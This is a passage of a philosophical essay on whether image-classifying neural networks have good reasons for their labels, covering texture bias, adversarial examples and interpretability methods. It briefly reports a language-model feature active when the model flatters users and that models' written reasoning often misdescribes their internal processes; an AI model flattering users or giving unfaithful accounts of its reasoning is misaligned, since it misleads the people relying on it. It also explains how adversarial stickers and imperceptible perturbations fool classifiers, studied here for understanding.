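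This network always follows texture when the cues conflict, but it can also classify images without texture. Its reliance on texture in a conflict therefore doesn't show that it needs texture. People's reasons can work the same way. A juror might trust a fingerprint over a witness whenever the two conflict, but still convict on the witness's word if there is no fingerprint.

### What newer networks changed

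Results for ResNet-50 are weak evidence about later systems. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, report that some newer networks favour shape about as much as people do, citing work on an image transformer with 22 billion parameters. Some also match or beat people at recognising distorted images. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on images together with text came closest to people in the features they relied on.

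Another approach changes the order of what a network sees during training. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) claims that networks become more robust and rely on shape when their training imitates how human sight develops. But it measures shape bias with the 2018 formula, so a high score would be more convincing alongside separate figures for shape and texture.

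Researchers can also ask whether networks and people treat the same things as similar. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had 91 people deliver pictures as gifts to one of two dinosaurs. The dinosaurs had opposite tastes, which had to be learned from feedback. One might like metal objects and the other everything else. Each picture appeared only once, so nobody could succeed by remembering the answers. In a second task, 82 people chose between pairs of pictures to earn points.

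Demircan and colleagues then used 86 networks to convert these pictures into lists of numbers. For each network, they trained a simple statistical model on the numbers for the pictures a person had already seen, and used it to predict that person's next choice. Versions of CLIP, the network trained on captioned pictures, filled the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second. Several predicted people's choices better than the feature that determined the right answer did, which suggests that they also predicted some of people's mistakes. Three methods of making networks more humanlike did not consistently improve these predictions.

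This is good evidence that CLIP groups pictures in a humanlike way. It is weaker evidence about how CLIP classifies, because the added statistical model did the learning and could pick whichever numbers were useful. A network can contain information about whether something is metal without its own labels depending on that information.

### Changes that people don't notice

Networks can also respond to features that people don't see. One network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After researchers altered the photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. Pictures altered or designed to make a network misclassify them are called adversarial examples. Physical objects can be adversarial examples too. A few stickers made one system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and a pair of printed glasses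 made another identify a man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87 per cent of the time.

Tiny changes can have large effects because they add up. Suppose a very simple network multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 squares by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds the results to get a score for "gibbon". Brightness runs from 0 to 255, and someone changes every square by 1:

each change in the direction of its weight: 10,000 × 1 × 0.01 = 100

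each change in a random direction: typically about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1

Neither change would be visible to a person, but the first moves the score a hundred times as far. An attacker who knows the weights can compute the right directions, much as gradient descent computes how to change the weights during training.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested the hypothesis that adversarial examples arise because ordinary photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust, and networks rely on them. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the right label across a given range of pictures, and robust if it still does when an adversary may alter each picture slightly. Many researchers had instead taken adversarial examples to show that networks had memorised meaningless quirks of their training pictures.

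To test this, they altered a picture of, say, a dog until a trained network called it a cat. They then labelled the altered picture "cat", although it still looked like a dog to any human being. They did this for a whole training set, trained a new network on the result and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. In one version they chose each false label at random. In another, every class had a fixed false label, so that all the dogs became "cats". The accuracies on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, were:

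- training on normal pictures and labels: 95.3 per cent
- altered pictures, random false labels: 63.3 per cent
- altered pictures, fixed false labels: 43.7 per cent

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The lowest figure is the most striking, because a network that had learned from the visible dogs in that training set would have called ordinary dogs "cats". To do well, it had to learn patterns from the invisible alterations that also held for unaltered photographs. This also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same useful patterns.

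The hypothesis doesn't explain all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that exploit no useful pattern, and a network trained on those learns nothing that carries over to normal pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation based on superposition, where a network stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap. An attacker might exploit that overlap rather than a pattern in the world. Any rival explanation would still have to account for the 43.7 per cent result.

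### Good predictions and severe tests

Many scientists have described neural networks as the best available models of human vision, chiefly because they predict people's errors and brain activity better than other models. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that such predictions are poor evidence that networks and brains work the same way. In most collections of photographs, an object's shape, texture, colour and background vary together, so a network that uses texture can predict the responses of a brain that uses shape.

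One benchmark they criticise is Brain-Score, which rates networks on how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. Some of its data come from experiments that varied one thing at a time, for instance by showing the same objects as photographs and as line drawings. Brain-Score averages over all the conditions, which discards the comparison that could reveal a difference between them. Similarly, the network that responds to grass would score 95 per cent across all the cow pictures, although it fails on every picture that tests whether it is responding to the cow or the grass.

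Mayo (2026), in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, connects this criticism with the general principle that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of exposing the claim as false. She describes an experiment by Bowers's group that could expose a false claim. People and networks learned to sort objects whose category depended on how their parts were arranged, such as whether one part was above another. When the experimenters swapped the arrangement but kept the parts, people changed their answers but the networks did not. The networks had relied on the parts, which had been enough to predict the labels during training.

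In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers gives an example from outside vision. The model Centaur predicted human behaviour better than older psychological models in 159 of 160 experiments. But when his group tested its short-term memory, it could often recall 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven. Bowers sees some progress, such as a Brain-Score competition to design tests that networks fail, but says journals still prefer reports of similarity. He isn't neutral about the journals, since he cites their rejections of his own group's work, but the Centaur results don't depend on that claim.

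Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos accept that some claims about networks are exaggerated and that real differences from human vision remain, including vulnerability to adversarial examples. But they think each failure applies only to the networks of its time, and they see no argument that later networks must fail too. They add that many traditional theories of vision can't be used to identify what is in a photograph, so nobody can test them on the tasks that networks fail. They think a good model has to predict as well as explain.

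This is a reasonable defence of networks as a research programme, but it doesn't answer Bowers's complaint about claims researchers have already made. A future network's success can't show that a present one works like human vision. The two sides may be answering different questions, since one can ask whether vision networks could ever classify as people do or whether a particular network already does. The first question is still open, and the answer to the second depends on tests of that network.

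### Do people pass the same tests?

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, replies to critics who use such failures to dismiss networks altogether. He calls their habit of overestimating people "anthropofabulation". He draws this lesson from research on animals, where psychologists have compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger behind a plastic screen, and attributed the difference in their scores to intelligence.

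Critics say networks need millions of examples where a child needs one. Buckner replies that a child who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets far more than one example. If vision takes in about twelve images a second, she receives about 7,200 views in that time, and her brain may replay them many times during sleep. He thinks tens of thousands would be a fairer count than one.

Buckner makes a similar case about nonsense images that networks confidently label. Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people such images and asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen. People did far better than chance. Buckner suggests that the images do look like members of those categories, as an inkblot can look like a duck. A person can add that the inkblot isn't a duck, but the networks had to choose a label from a list. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) also altered a picture of a cat so that people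 who saw it only briefly often took it for a dog.

The silhouettes on the buttons in the 2018 experiment are a good example of the unequal conditions Buckner means. His objection is weaker against the experiment on the arrangement of parts, in which people and networks both learned from labelled examples but only the people responded to the swap. The fact that people have weaknesses too doesn't show that they rely on the same features as networks, and Buckner doesn't claim that it does. He argues that we can't conclude a system isn't intelligent just because it fails in a way that looks odd to us.

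Another reason to resist that step is that a network could use quite different features from people and still have good grounds for its answers. Bowers asks only whether the features are the same, which matters to anyone who wants a model of human vision.

### Can an invisible pattern be a good reason?

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) compares the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found with a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Call a thing "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. The emeralds examined so far fit both words equally well, but we expect future emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that natural selection gave people a sense of similarity that picks out green things, because noticing them helped our ancestors survive.

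That gives people some reason to trust the similarities they notice, but no reason to distrust all others. In the experiment with the arranged parts, both the parts and their arrangement predicted the label during training, so the examples didn't determine which to use. People preferred the arrangement, but a creature with a different history might reasonably have preferred the parts.

Buckner gives the example of birds with an extra type of colour receptor, which can see contrasts in feathers that look uniformly dark to most people. Nobody would call a bird irrational for choosing a mate by a difference we can't see. By his ecological standard, features that fit the environment can justify a judgment even if humans can't perceive them. He also speculates that patterns people can't perceive help networks predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold, a network built for that task, won the first protein-folding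 competition it entered.

However, a pattern can predict something without belonging to it. When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest gave him the jagged visual disturbance of a migraine. He had it nowhere else in the country, so it was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest. But his visual system produced it, and another cyclist would not have seen it. Engineers call such by-products artifacts. A lens flare in a photograph is another example. It carries information about where the light is, but the lens determines its shape. A network's invisible patterns might be artifacts too, useful only as long as the camera, the file format or the network stays the same.

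Buckner suggests several ways to find out. Researchers could trace which design choices produce which patterns, or check whether very different methods find the same one. Adversarial examples do carry over from one network to another, but this is only weak evidence of the second kind because the networks have much in common. He also proposes asking whether changing the feature changes anything else, as treating his migraine would not have changed the forest. That test suits proteins better than pictures of animals. Dyeing a panda's fur doesn't turn it into a gibbon, yet the fur is a good sign of a panda, so an invisible pattern could also be a good sign even if altering it leaves the animal a panda. For classification, it would be more useful to photograph the same panda with a different camera, and then a gibbon with the first camera, to see whether the pattern stays with the animal and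 is therefore evidence about it.

Even a pattern that passes this test may be good in one environment and bad in another. Suppose that an invisible pattern gives the right label for 95 per cent of normal pictures and for none that an attacker has altered, while shape gives the right label for 90 per cent of both:

no altered pictures: pattern 95 per cent, shape 90 per cent

one picture in ten altered: pattern 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 per cent, shape 90 per cent

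The pattern is a better guide than shape unless more than about one picture in nineteen is an attack. A network that sorts holiday photographs will seldom be shown one, so by an ecological standard it does well to use the pattern. Shape is the better guide for a network that reads road signs, even if attacks are much rarer, because people can put stickers on the signs and a mistake can kill someone.

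So whether a network classifies for the right reasons depends on which environment we choose, and neither extreme works. If only the training pictures count, every successful shortcut is rational, including identifying cows by the grass around them. If a feature must work in every possible environment, nothing passes, and even human vision fails, because a straight stick looks bent in water. The most plausible choice is the environment in which people use the network, but no cue is right for every use. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on everyday photographs rely most on shape, while those trained on medical images rely more on colour and those trained on satellite images more on texture. Shape would be a poor cue for recognising forests in satellite images, because a forest seen from above has no standard outline.

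A defender of the network can therefore say that relying on a pattern isn't irrational merely because the pattern is invisible to people. But the network may fit its environment only because someone happened to use it there. The monkey that judges berries by their smell is more plausibly using a reason if it would stop once smell no longer indicated food. A classifier with fixed weights can't stop using a pattern that becomes unreliable when an engineer moves it from holiday photographs to road signs. The engineer has to notice the problem herself, and she can't do that by looking at the pictures because she can't see the pattern.

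## Can a network's inner states be interpreted as reasons?

If an engineer can't tell from the pictures which pattern her classifier relies on, she can look for it inside the network. She can record each unit's activity for any picture, then change that activity and run the network again, which nobody can do with the brain of the man in the post office. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal parts produce its outputs, is good at finding causes, but it is less clear that any of these causes are reasons.

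An ordinary classifier doesn't meet the conditions that several philosophers set for acting for a reason, so "reason" has to mean less when applied to a classifier than when applied to a person. But we can still ask whether a state inside the network is related to the network's answer the way a person's reason is related to her conclusion.

### Information, support and influence

A reason counts in favour of something, and a cause need not. So a state inside a network is a plausible candidate for a reason if it meets three conditions:

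- Information: the state varies with some feature of the picture, such as whether it contains stripes.
- Support: the feature is evidence that the output is right.
- Influence: changing the state changes the output in the way the feature would justify.

A unit that is equally active for every picture carries no information about which animal is shown, but it might still influence the answer. If the rest of the network depends on it, switching it off will ruin every answer, but it can't be a reason for calling one picture a zebra and another a horse. A unit that responds to snow does carry information, and an accident of training might have left it slightly raising the score for "zebra", but snow is no evidence of zebras. And a unit might respond to stripes, which are good evidence of zebras, yet have no effect on any label. The network would then be like the woman who knows about refraction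 but believes her stick is straight only because a fortune-teller told her so.

A thermostat also meets all three conditions. The bend in its metal strip varies with the temperature, a cold room is a reason to turn on the heating, and bending the strip by hand turns the heating on. Dretske would exclude the thermostat by asking how the bend came to control the heating. For a network, the answer to the equivalent question depends on its training. The three conditions can therefore identify which states could be a network's reasons, but they can't establish that it has reasons at all.

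### The car detector

An early example comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, who proposed studying vision networks one neuron at a time, even if it took thousands of hours. They looked for circuits, which are groups of connected units whose joint work a person can understand. One of their circuits, in an image classifier from 2014, detects cars. The car detector receives its input from units that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels, and it matters where these are. Windows raise its activity at the top of the area it covers and lower it at the bottom, while wheels do the reverse. With invented figures, and leaving out the car body:

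windows above wheels: 5 + 5 = 10

wheels above windows: −5 − 5 = −10, replaced with 0

The windows and wheels resemble reasons in that a person might mention them if asked how she knew she was looking at a car. The circuit does well on information and support, since its units respond to windows and wheels, and windows above wheels are good evidence of a car. The weights also give some evidence of influence, because they show that an active wheel detector makes the car detector more active. But they don't show how much the final label depends on the car detector, since the network may have other routes to "car". To find out, someone would have to switch the car detector off and see which labels change.

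The next layer is harder to interpret because it spreads the information about cars over several units that respond mainly to dogs, with no unit devoted to cars. This overlap of stored features is called superposition, and it may also explain some adversarial examples. Researchers have since developed more automatic methods, partly to deal with superposition and partly because nobody can trace a large network by hand.

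### Reasons as lists of numbers

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, offer a way to interpret any unit in a neural network as a reason. They start from a philosophical view of epistemic reasons. On this view, reasons have strengths, and a reason for a proposition makes a person more confident of it. Dark clouds and a weather forecast can both be reasons to expect rain, and the same clouds can be a reason to expect that someone will cancel tonight's party. Because reasons can conflict, a rational person combines all those available to her before forming a belief. Hornischer and Leitgeb compare this to adding physical forces.

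To apply this to a classifier, they choose a set of labelled pictures and call each one a possible world. They treat a proposition as the set of pictures it is true of, so "this is a cow" is the set of cow pictures. A unit's reasons vector lists its activation for each picture. Computing it only requires running the pictures through the network and recording these activations.

The next step turns this list into a strength. Each picture starts with a probability, usually the same for all of them. The method multiplies each probability by *e* to the power of the unit's activation for that picture, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The unit's strength for a proposition depends on how much this changes the odds that the proposition is true:

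strength = ½ × log (odds after ÷ odds before)

The logarithm is the natural one. A positive strength means that the unit favours the proposition, a negative one that it counts against it. Take a unit that responds to grass, and a set of four pictures:

cow on thick grass: activation 2, e² ≈ 7.39

cow on thin grass: activation 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72

car on a road: activation 0, e⁰ = 1

boat at sea: activation 0, e⁰ = 1

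odds of "cow" before: 2 ÷ 2 = 1

odds of "cow" after: (7.39 + 2.72) ÷ (1 + 1) ≈ 5.05

strength for "cow": ½ × log 5.05 ≈ 0.81

Hornischer and Leitgeb trained a network to read handwritten digits. One of its neurons has a strength of 2.36 for "this is a 3", which means it multiplies the odds that the digit is a 3 by about 112. To interpret a group of neurons, Hornischer and Leitgeb add their vectors and calculate the strength from the total.

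The result depends on the choice of pictures. Suppose we replace the last three with a cow on a beach, a horse on thick grass and a car on a road. The activations are then 2 and 0 for the cows and the same for the others, so the odds don't change and the unit's strength for "cow" is 0. It seems right that grass should be a reason in one environment and not in another. But the method can't determine which environment matters, so a network that recognises cows by grass will look as if it has good reasons whenever the chosen pictures share the bias of its training.

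The strength also depends on the scale of a unit's activity. If an engineer doubled everything that comes into the grass unit and halved the weights that lead out of it, the network would give the same answers. But the unit's activations for the first four pictures would be 4, 2, 0 and 0, and its strength for "cow" would rise from 0.81 to 1.72. So a unit with a higher strength isn't necessarily more important to the output. The formula uses only a unit's activations, and would give the unit the same score even if it had no outgoing connections, so measuring its influence on the output requires intervening on the network.

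### Changing the neurons

Hornischer and Leitgeb did this first with their digit reader, a small convolutional network that was right more than 99 per cent of the time. They calculated strengths from 1,024 pictures that were not in its training data, then changed the activity of neurons in a hidden layer of 128.

In one test, the researchers took pictures of a given digit, such as 7, and drastically changed the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against "7". For every digit except 1, the network always stopped giving the right answer. In a harder test, they took pictures of other digits and changed the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for "7", to see whether the network would answer "7". This worked about 60 per cent of the time for every digit except 3, 4 and 9.

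The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Drastic changes to a sixth of the layer might spoil the answer whichever neurons they affected, and Hornischer and Leitgeb report no comparison with randomly chosen neurons. The harder test is more convincing, since a network that switched to another digit at random would give the right one only about one time in nine. So the strengths do help to identify neurons with the right kind of influence. In Hornischer and Leitgeb's terms, the interpretation is faithful, meaning that interventions based on it have the effects one would expect.

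They also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which classified extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. In its last layer they changed the five neurons that most favoured the answer it had given and the five that counted most against it. This reversed 97.9 per cent of its correct "positive" answers and 98.6 per cent of its correct "negative" ones. These figures are impressive for so few neurons, but the changes were again extreme. For a "positive" answer, a neuron with an average activation of 1 and a current activation of 3 would have been set to −14. The average probability of the original answer fell from 67.2 to 27.8 per cent for "positive" and from 69.1 to 2.4 per cent for "negative". Hornischer and Leitgeb do not report how far the probability of the opposite answer rose, which would help to distinguish a change of answer from general disruption. A milder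 change supports their case, although it was made in a different task. Setting the five neurons that most favoured "positive" to twice their average activation made the model's opinions of the film *Titanic* more positive. To make the opinions more negative, however, they set the corresponding neurons to 20 times their average.

In the digit reader, the strengths are low in the early layers and higher towards the end, and the output neuron for each digit strongly favours that digit. This raises a philosophical problem, because the activity of the output neuron for "3" is the network's answer, not a reason for it. The reasons should lie in earlier layers, where units respond to curves and strokes. Hornischer and Leitgeb's method allows them to look for these reasons by calculating strengths for other propositions, such as "there is a loop at the top", but their experiments with digits and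 reviews use only propositions about the answer.

### Training a network to have better reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb claim that their method is useful as well as faithful, because engineers can train a network to have better reasons. They added a term to the loss that rewards each output neuron for having a high strength for its own digit. Accuracy hardly changed, at 99.12 per cent with the extra term and 99.11 without it, but the network resisted attacks better. When they altered the pictures to mislead it, its accuracy was:

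- smaller alterations: 78.6 per cent with the extra training, 69.9 without
- larger alterations: 44.6 per cent with the extra training, 27.1 without

The network also did better on the harder intervention test, with success rates between 60 and 80 per cent for every digit. Hornischer and Leitgeb find the gain in robustness remarkable because nothing in the training was designed to resist attacks.

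Better reasons probably don't explain this gain. Hornischer and Leitgeb also tried a different extra term, which rewards an output neuron for being active on pictures of its digit and inactive on all others. That version succeeded well over 90 per cent of the time on the harder intervention test, for every digit except 2, and its pictures formed clearer clusters by digit. By their own measures, the network's reasons had improved more than with the first term, but it was no more robust than a normal network. The first term may have weakened the attack by pushing the scores for different digits further apart, which can flatten the slopes that this kind of attack follows without improving the network's grounds for its answers. Tests with several kinds of attack, which Hornischer and Leitgeb recommend for future work, could show whether this happened.

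Both terms also apply to the output neurons, so they reward the network for a strong correct answer, however it gets there. A network trained this way on the biased cow pictures could earn the full reward by relying on the grass. To improve the network's reasons in the ordinary sense, training would have to favour some ways of reaching the answer over others.

Their test of fairness has a similar weakness. They trained networks to predict whether people in Alabama earned more than a certain amount, and penalised any difference between men and women in how strongly the output favoured a positive prediction. With a threshold of $25,000, the penalty reduced that difference without making the predictions worse, but the training was designed to reduce it. With a threshold of $50,000, even the normal network showed no such difference, so better reasons can hardly explain why the penalised network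 did better on a standard measure that compares how often each group receives a positive prediction.

### From features to beliefs

A unit that responds to wheels corresponds to the concept "wheel", which isn't evidence for anything on its own. To support "car", it needs to be part of a proposition, such as "there is a wheel at the bottom of the picture". This is one reason to agree with the philosopher of mind Chalmers, who argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers should look for propositions as well as concepts. He points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The interpreter also needs to know the system's propositional attitudes, such as what it believes and wants, because a system that represents an earthquake might be predicting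 one or trying to cause one.

Chalmers proposes thought logging as a long-term goal. One system would examine another and list its most important attitudes as they change. A more ambitious version, reason logging, would also link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier one played a substantial role in forming it. This method would also record causes that are not reasons. For Boghossian's depressive, for example, it would list the thought that he is having fun as his reason for thinking of the world's suffering. To leave that link out, the logging system would also have to assess whether one thought supports the other.

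Chalmers draws on two principles about what a state represents. Under the information principle, what a state represents depends on what it correlates with, either now or in the conditions in which the system evolved or learned. Under the use principle, what it represents depends on the processing and behaviour it produces. He thinks the information principle works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that the use principle often leaves several interpretations open.

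In an experiment he describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) relied on both. They trained a network to play the board game Othello, and then trained probes, simple classifiers that take the network's activations as input. A probe could detect whether a particular square held a black piece. When the researchers changed the activations to match a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece better. A piece's colour also affects which moves make sense, so this example meets the support condition as well. It is a better case than the car detector for calling an internal state a reason, because the researchers changed the state and saw an appropriate change in the network's moves.

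To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers suggests speaking of generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. Their contents can be like pictures or maps instead of sentences, which makes the idea easier to apply to vision. But it is difficult to find more than one kind of attitude in an image classifier. According to a principle that Chalmers considers central, a system wants something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring it about if the system's beliefs were true. A classifier's only action is to produce a label, so nothing it does could show whether it believes that there is a wheel or merely supposes it. An interpreter would have much more evidence about the attitudes of a robot that used the classifier to find its charging station.

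### Charity and the intentional stance

Chalmers compares this project with one that Donald Davidson and David Lewis pursued in the 1970s. Both asked how to work out what a person believes and wants, starting with no knowledge of either. Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour, while Lewis's can use all the physical facts, including those about the brain. Someone who examines a network's internal states is closer to Lewis's interpreter.

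Suppose that a stranger utters the same unfamiliar sentence every time it starts to rain. The sentence might mean "it is raining", or it might mean "it is dry" and she is wrong every time. Her behaviour fits both interpretations. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and largely fit together. Davidson thinks this assumption is necessary, because an interpreter who allowed for any amount of error could never work out what the stranger meant.

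Daniel Dennett's intentional stance applies to machines as well as people. Someone who takes this stance treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, the easiest way to predict a strong chess program's next move is to look for the best move. In Dennett's view, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has beliefs, even if no part of it corresponds to any particular belief.

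Neither approach requires the system to be perfectly rational. Cherniak proposed his minimal condition in reply to views that demanded perfect rationality, and it suggests that an interpreter need only assume that the system makes some of the appropriate inferences and avoids some contradictions. Chalmers likewise expects an AI system with beliefs and desires to act on them at least roughly, but he allows that its psychology might otherwise be quite unlike ours.

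Knowing how a network works inside reduces the need for charity but doesn't remove it. Suppose a unit is active when a picture contains wheels but raises the score for "cat". The information principle implies that the unit represents wheels and that the network uses it badly. Under the use principle, it might instead represent some feature of cats and respond to the wrong things. An interpreter would learn more from the training pictures. If many of the cats in them were sitting beside bicycles, the unit represents wheels and the network had some grounds for using it as it does. This interpretation is still charitable, but the interpreter can check it against the pictures.

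Charitable interpretation may also lead us to attribute beliefs to systems that have none. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, makes this objection to interpretivism, the view that having mental states is just being open to this kind of interpretation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, more cautiously describes such models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Researchers can use these terms to predict behaviour without claiming that the states are real beliefs. The terms can't settle whether they are, because, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out, there is no generally accepted theory of belief. Some theories identify beliefs with internal representations, and others define them by how they correspond to behaviour.

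### When an answer looks irrational

An interpreter who assumes rationality needs to know what to do when it seems to fail. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, note that social scientists have long faced this problem when studying other cultures. A famous case comes from E. E. Evans-Pritchard's 1937 book on the Azande of central Africa, who believed that witchcraft passes from father to son. This seems to imply that if one man is a witch, so are all the men in his family line, but the Azande did not draw that conclusion. They may have been reasoning badly, or Evans-Pritchard may have misunderstood what they meant by a witch. They may also have had no practical interest in the question, in which case Cherniak would not criticise them, since he requires only inferences that seem useful to the believer.

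Browning and Theunissen recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches social scientists have developed for such cases. They think these approaches also help us recognise when behaviour is irrational and a non-rational explanation would be better. For example, a network labelled a panda "gibbon" after an invisible alteration to the image. If the alteration contained a pattern that usually indicates gibbons, we can explain the network's answer by the evidence it used. If the alteration only exploited an overlap between stored features, the explanation is more like that of a belief caused by a blow to the head. Both explanations can be useful, but they have different consequences for an engineer who wants to prevent the mistake, so she can't simply choose the one she prefers.

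An ingenious interpreter can make almost any mistake look rational by attributing a false belief that would justify it. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain some misbehaviour by AI systems as rational given a mistaken model of the world. By contrast, *In LLM reasoning, there is irrationality on top of value misalignment* (2026) measures irrationality separately from bad values, and reports that improving a language model's values reduces its irrationality but does not eliminate it.

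An interpreter can limit charity by checking whether the errors form a pattern. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide the errors of advanced language models into systematic ones and those that vary between attempts. The same division would help with a vision network. If the network labels a hundred nearly identical photographs of a zebra "horse", the interpreter can look for something that it consistently treats as evidence of a horse. But if it answers "horse", "fence", "piano" and "zebra" in no apparent order, no stable belief will explain the results, and she has to look for a fault.

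Researchers also disagree about which standard a system has to fail to count as irrational. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found that AI researchers generally judge rationality by whether a system reaches the best outcome, economists by whether it maximises utility, and philosophers by whether its reasoning is logical and its beliefs justified. Psychologists disagree among themselves. A learning program that sometimes acts at random to explore its surroundings looks irrational if each move is judged separately, but it may do better in the long run.

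Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe a further conflict that arises when people judge a system by a standard it was never trained to meet. Engineers train language models to predict the next word, but users assess the output as they would human speech. Similarly, the network that recognised cows by grass was rewarded for correct labels, whether its grounds for them were good or bad. Its training explains why its grounds are poor but doesn't make them any better. In the same way, we criticise people for logical fallacies in their writing, even though natural selection didn't favour our ancestors for avoiding them there.

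### Present but unused

Even a successful probe may show only that a network contains some information, not that the network uses it. A probe might identify the colour of the sky from the inner states of a network that classifies animals by shape, even though the network would give the same labels without that information. Hornischer and Leitgeb cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues whose title reports that sparse auto-encoders, a popular tool for finding features, "can interpret randomly initialized transformers". A network with random weights has learned nothing, so finding interpretable features does not by itself show that training produced them.

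Interventions are a better guide, but they can mislead in both directions. Suppose that a car's wheels and windows each add 3 points to a score, and that the network answers "car" at 2 points or more:

wheels and windows: 3 + 3 = 6, so "car"

wheel unit switched off: 3, so "car"

both units switched off: 0, so not "car"

Someone who switched off only the wheel unit would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use wheels. A person can also have two sufficient reasons for a belief and keep the belief when she loses one of them. The opposite mistake can occur when an experimenter forces a unit far outside its normal range, because the output may then change through connections that never make a difference with real pictures.

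Asking a system for its reasons isn't a reliable alternative. Chalmers notes that the reasoning that language models write out often misdescribes their internal processes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 result from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory, where replacing a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task. In that task, at least, the written steps were not the model's reasons for its answer, even when they supported it.

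### Several interpretations of one unit

The same measurements can also fit more than one account of what a unit represents. If every wheel in a set of pictures is a dark disc near the ground, "wheel detector" and "detector of dark discs near the ground" may describe a unit equally well. An experimenter can test which description is right with a picture of a black plate on a lawn, but she has to think of the alternative first, and there will always be others she hasn't thought of.

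Chalmers mentions a case in which it is unclear whether a state represents anything. Researchers at Anthropic used a sparse auto-encoder to describe the activity of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in terms of 34 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at a time. One feature is active when the model flatters its user. It might represent flattery, perhaps as something the model is aiming at. But people often flatter others without thinking about flattery, and the feature might just be part of what makes the model flatter, in which case it would be a cause of the flattery but not a reason for it.

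Sparse auto-encoders are meant to separate features that a network mixes together. One model has a feature that is active for both pictures and descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplify it, the model's output keeps returning to the bridge. But other bridges can also activate the feature, so the separation is incomplete.

Hornischer and Leitgeb approach mixed units differently, by letting one unit be a reason for several propositions. Take eight pictures: two cars, two dogs, two boats and two trees. One unit has an activation of 2 for cars and dogs and 0 for everything else. Another has an activation of 2 for cars and boats and 0 for everything else. Their strengths for "car" are:

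either unit alone: 0.43

both units together: 1.17

Each unit is ambiguous, but only cars activate both, so together they support "car" much more strongly than either does alone. This describes well how a network can identify cars without a unit devoted to them. But the strengths summarise how the units behave across all eight pictures, and are the same whichever picture the network is given. A picture of a dog activates the first unit, whose strength for "car" is still 0.43. To find the network's reasons for calling that picture a dog, an engineer has to find out which other units were active and how the later layers combined them.
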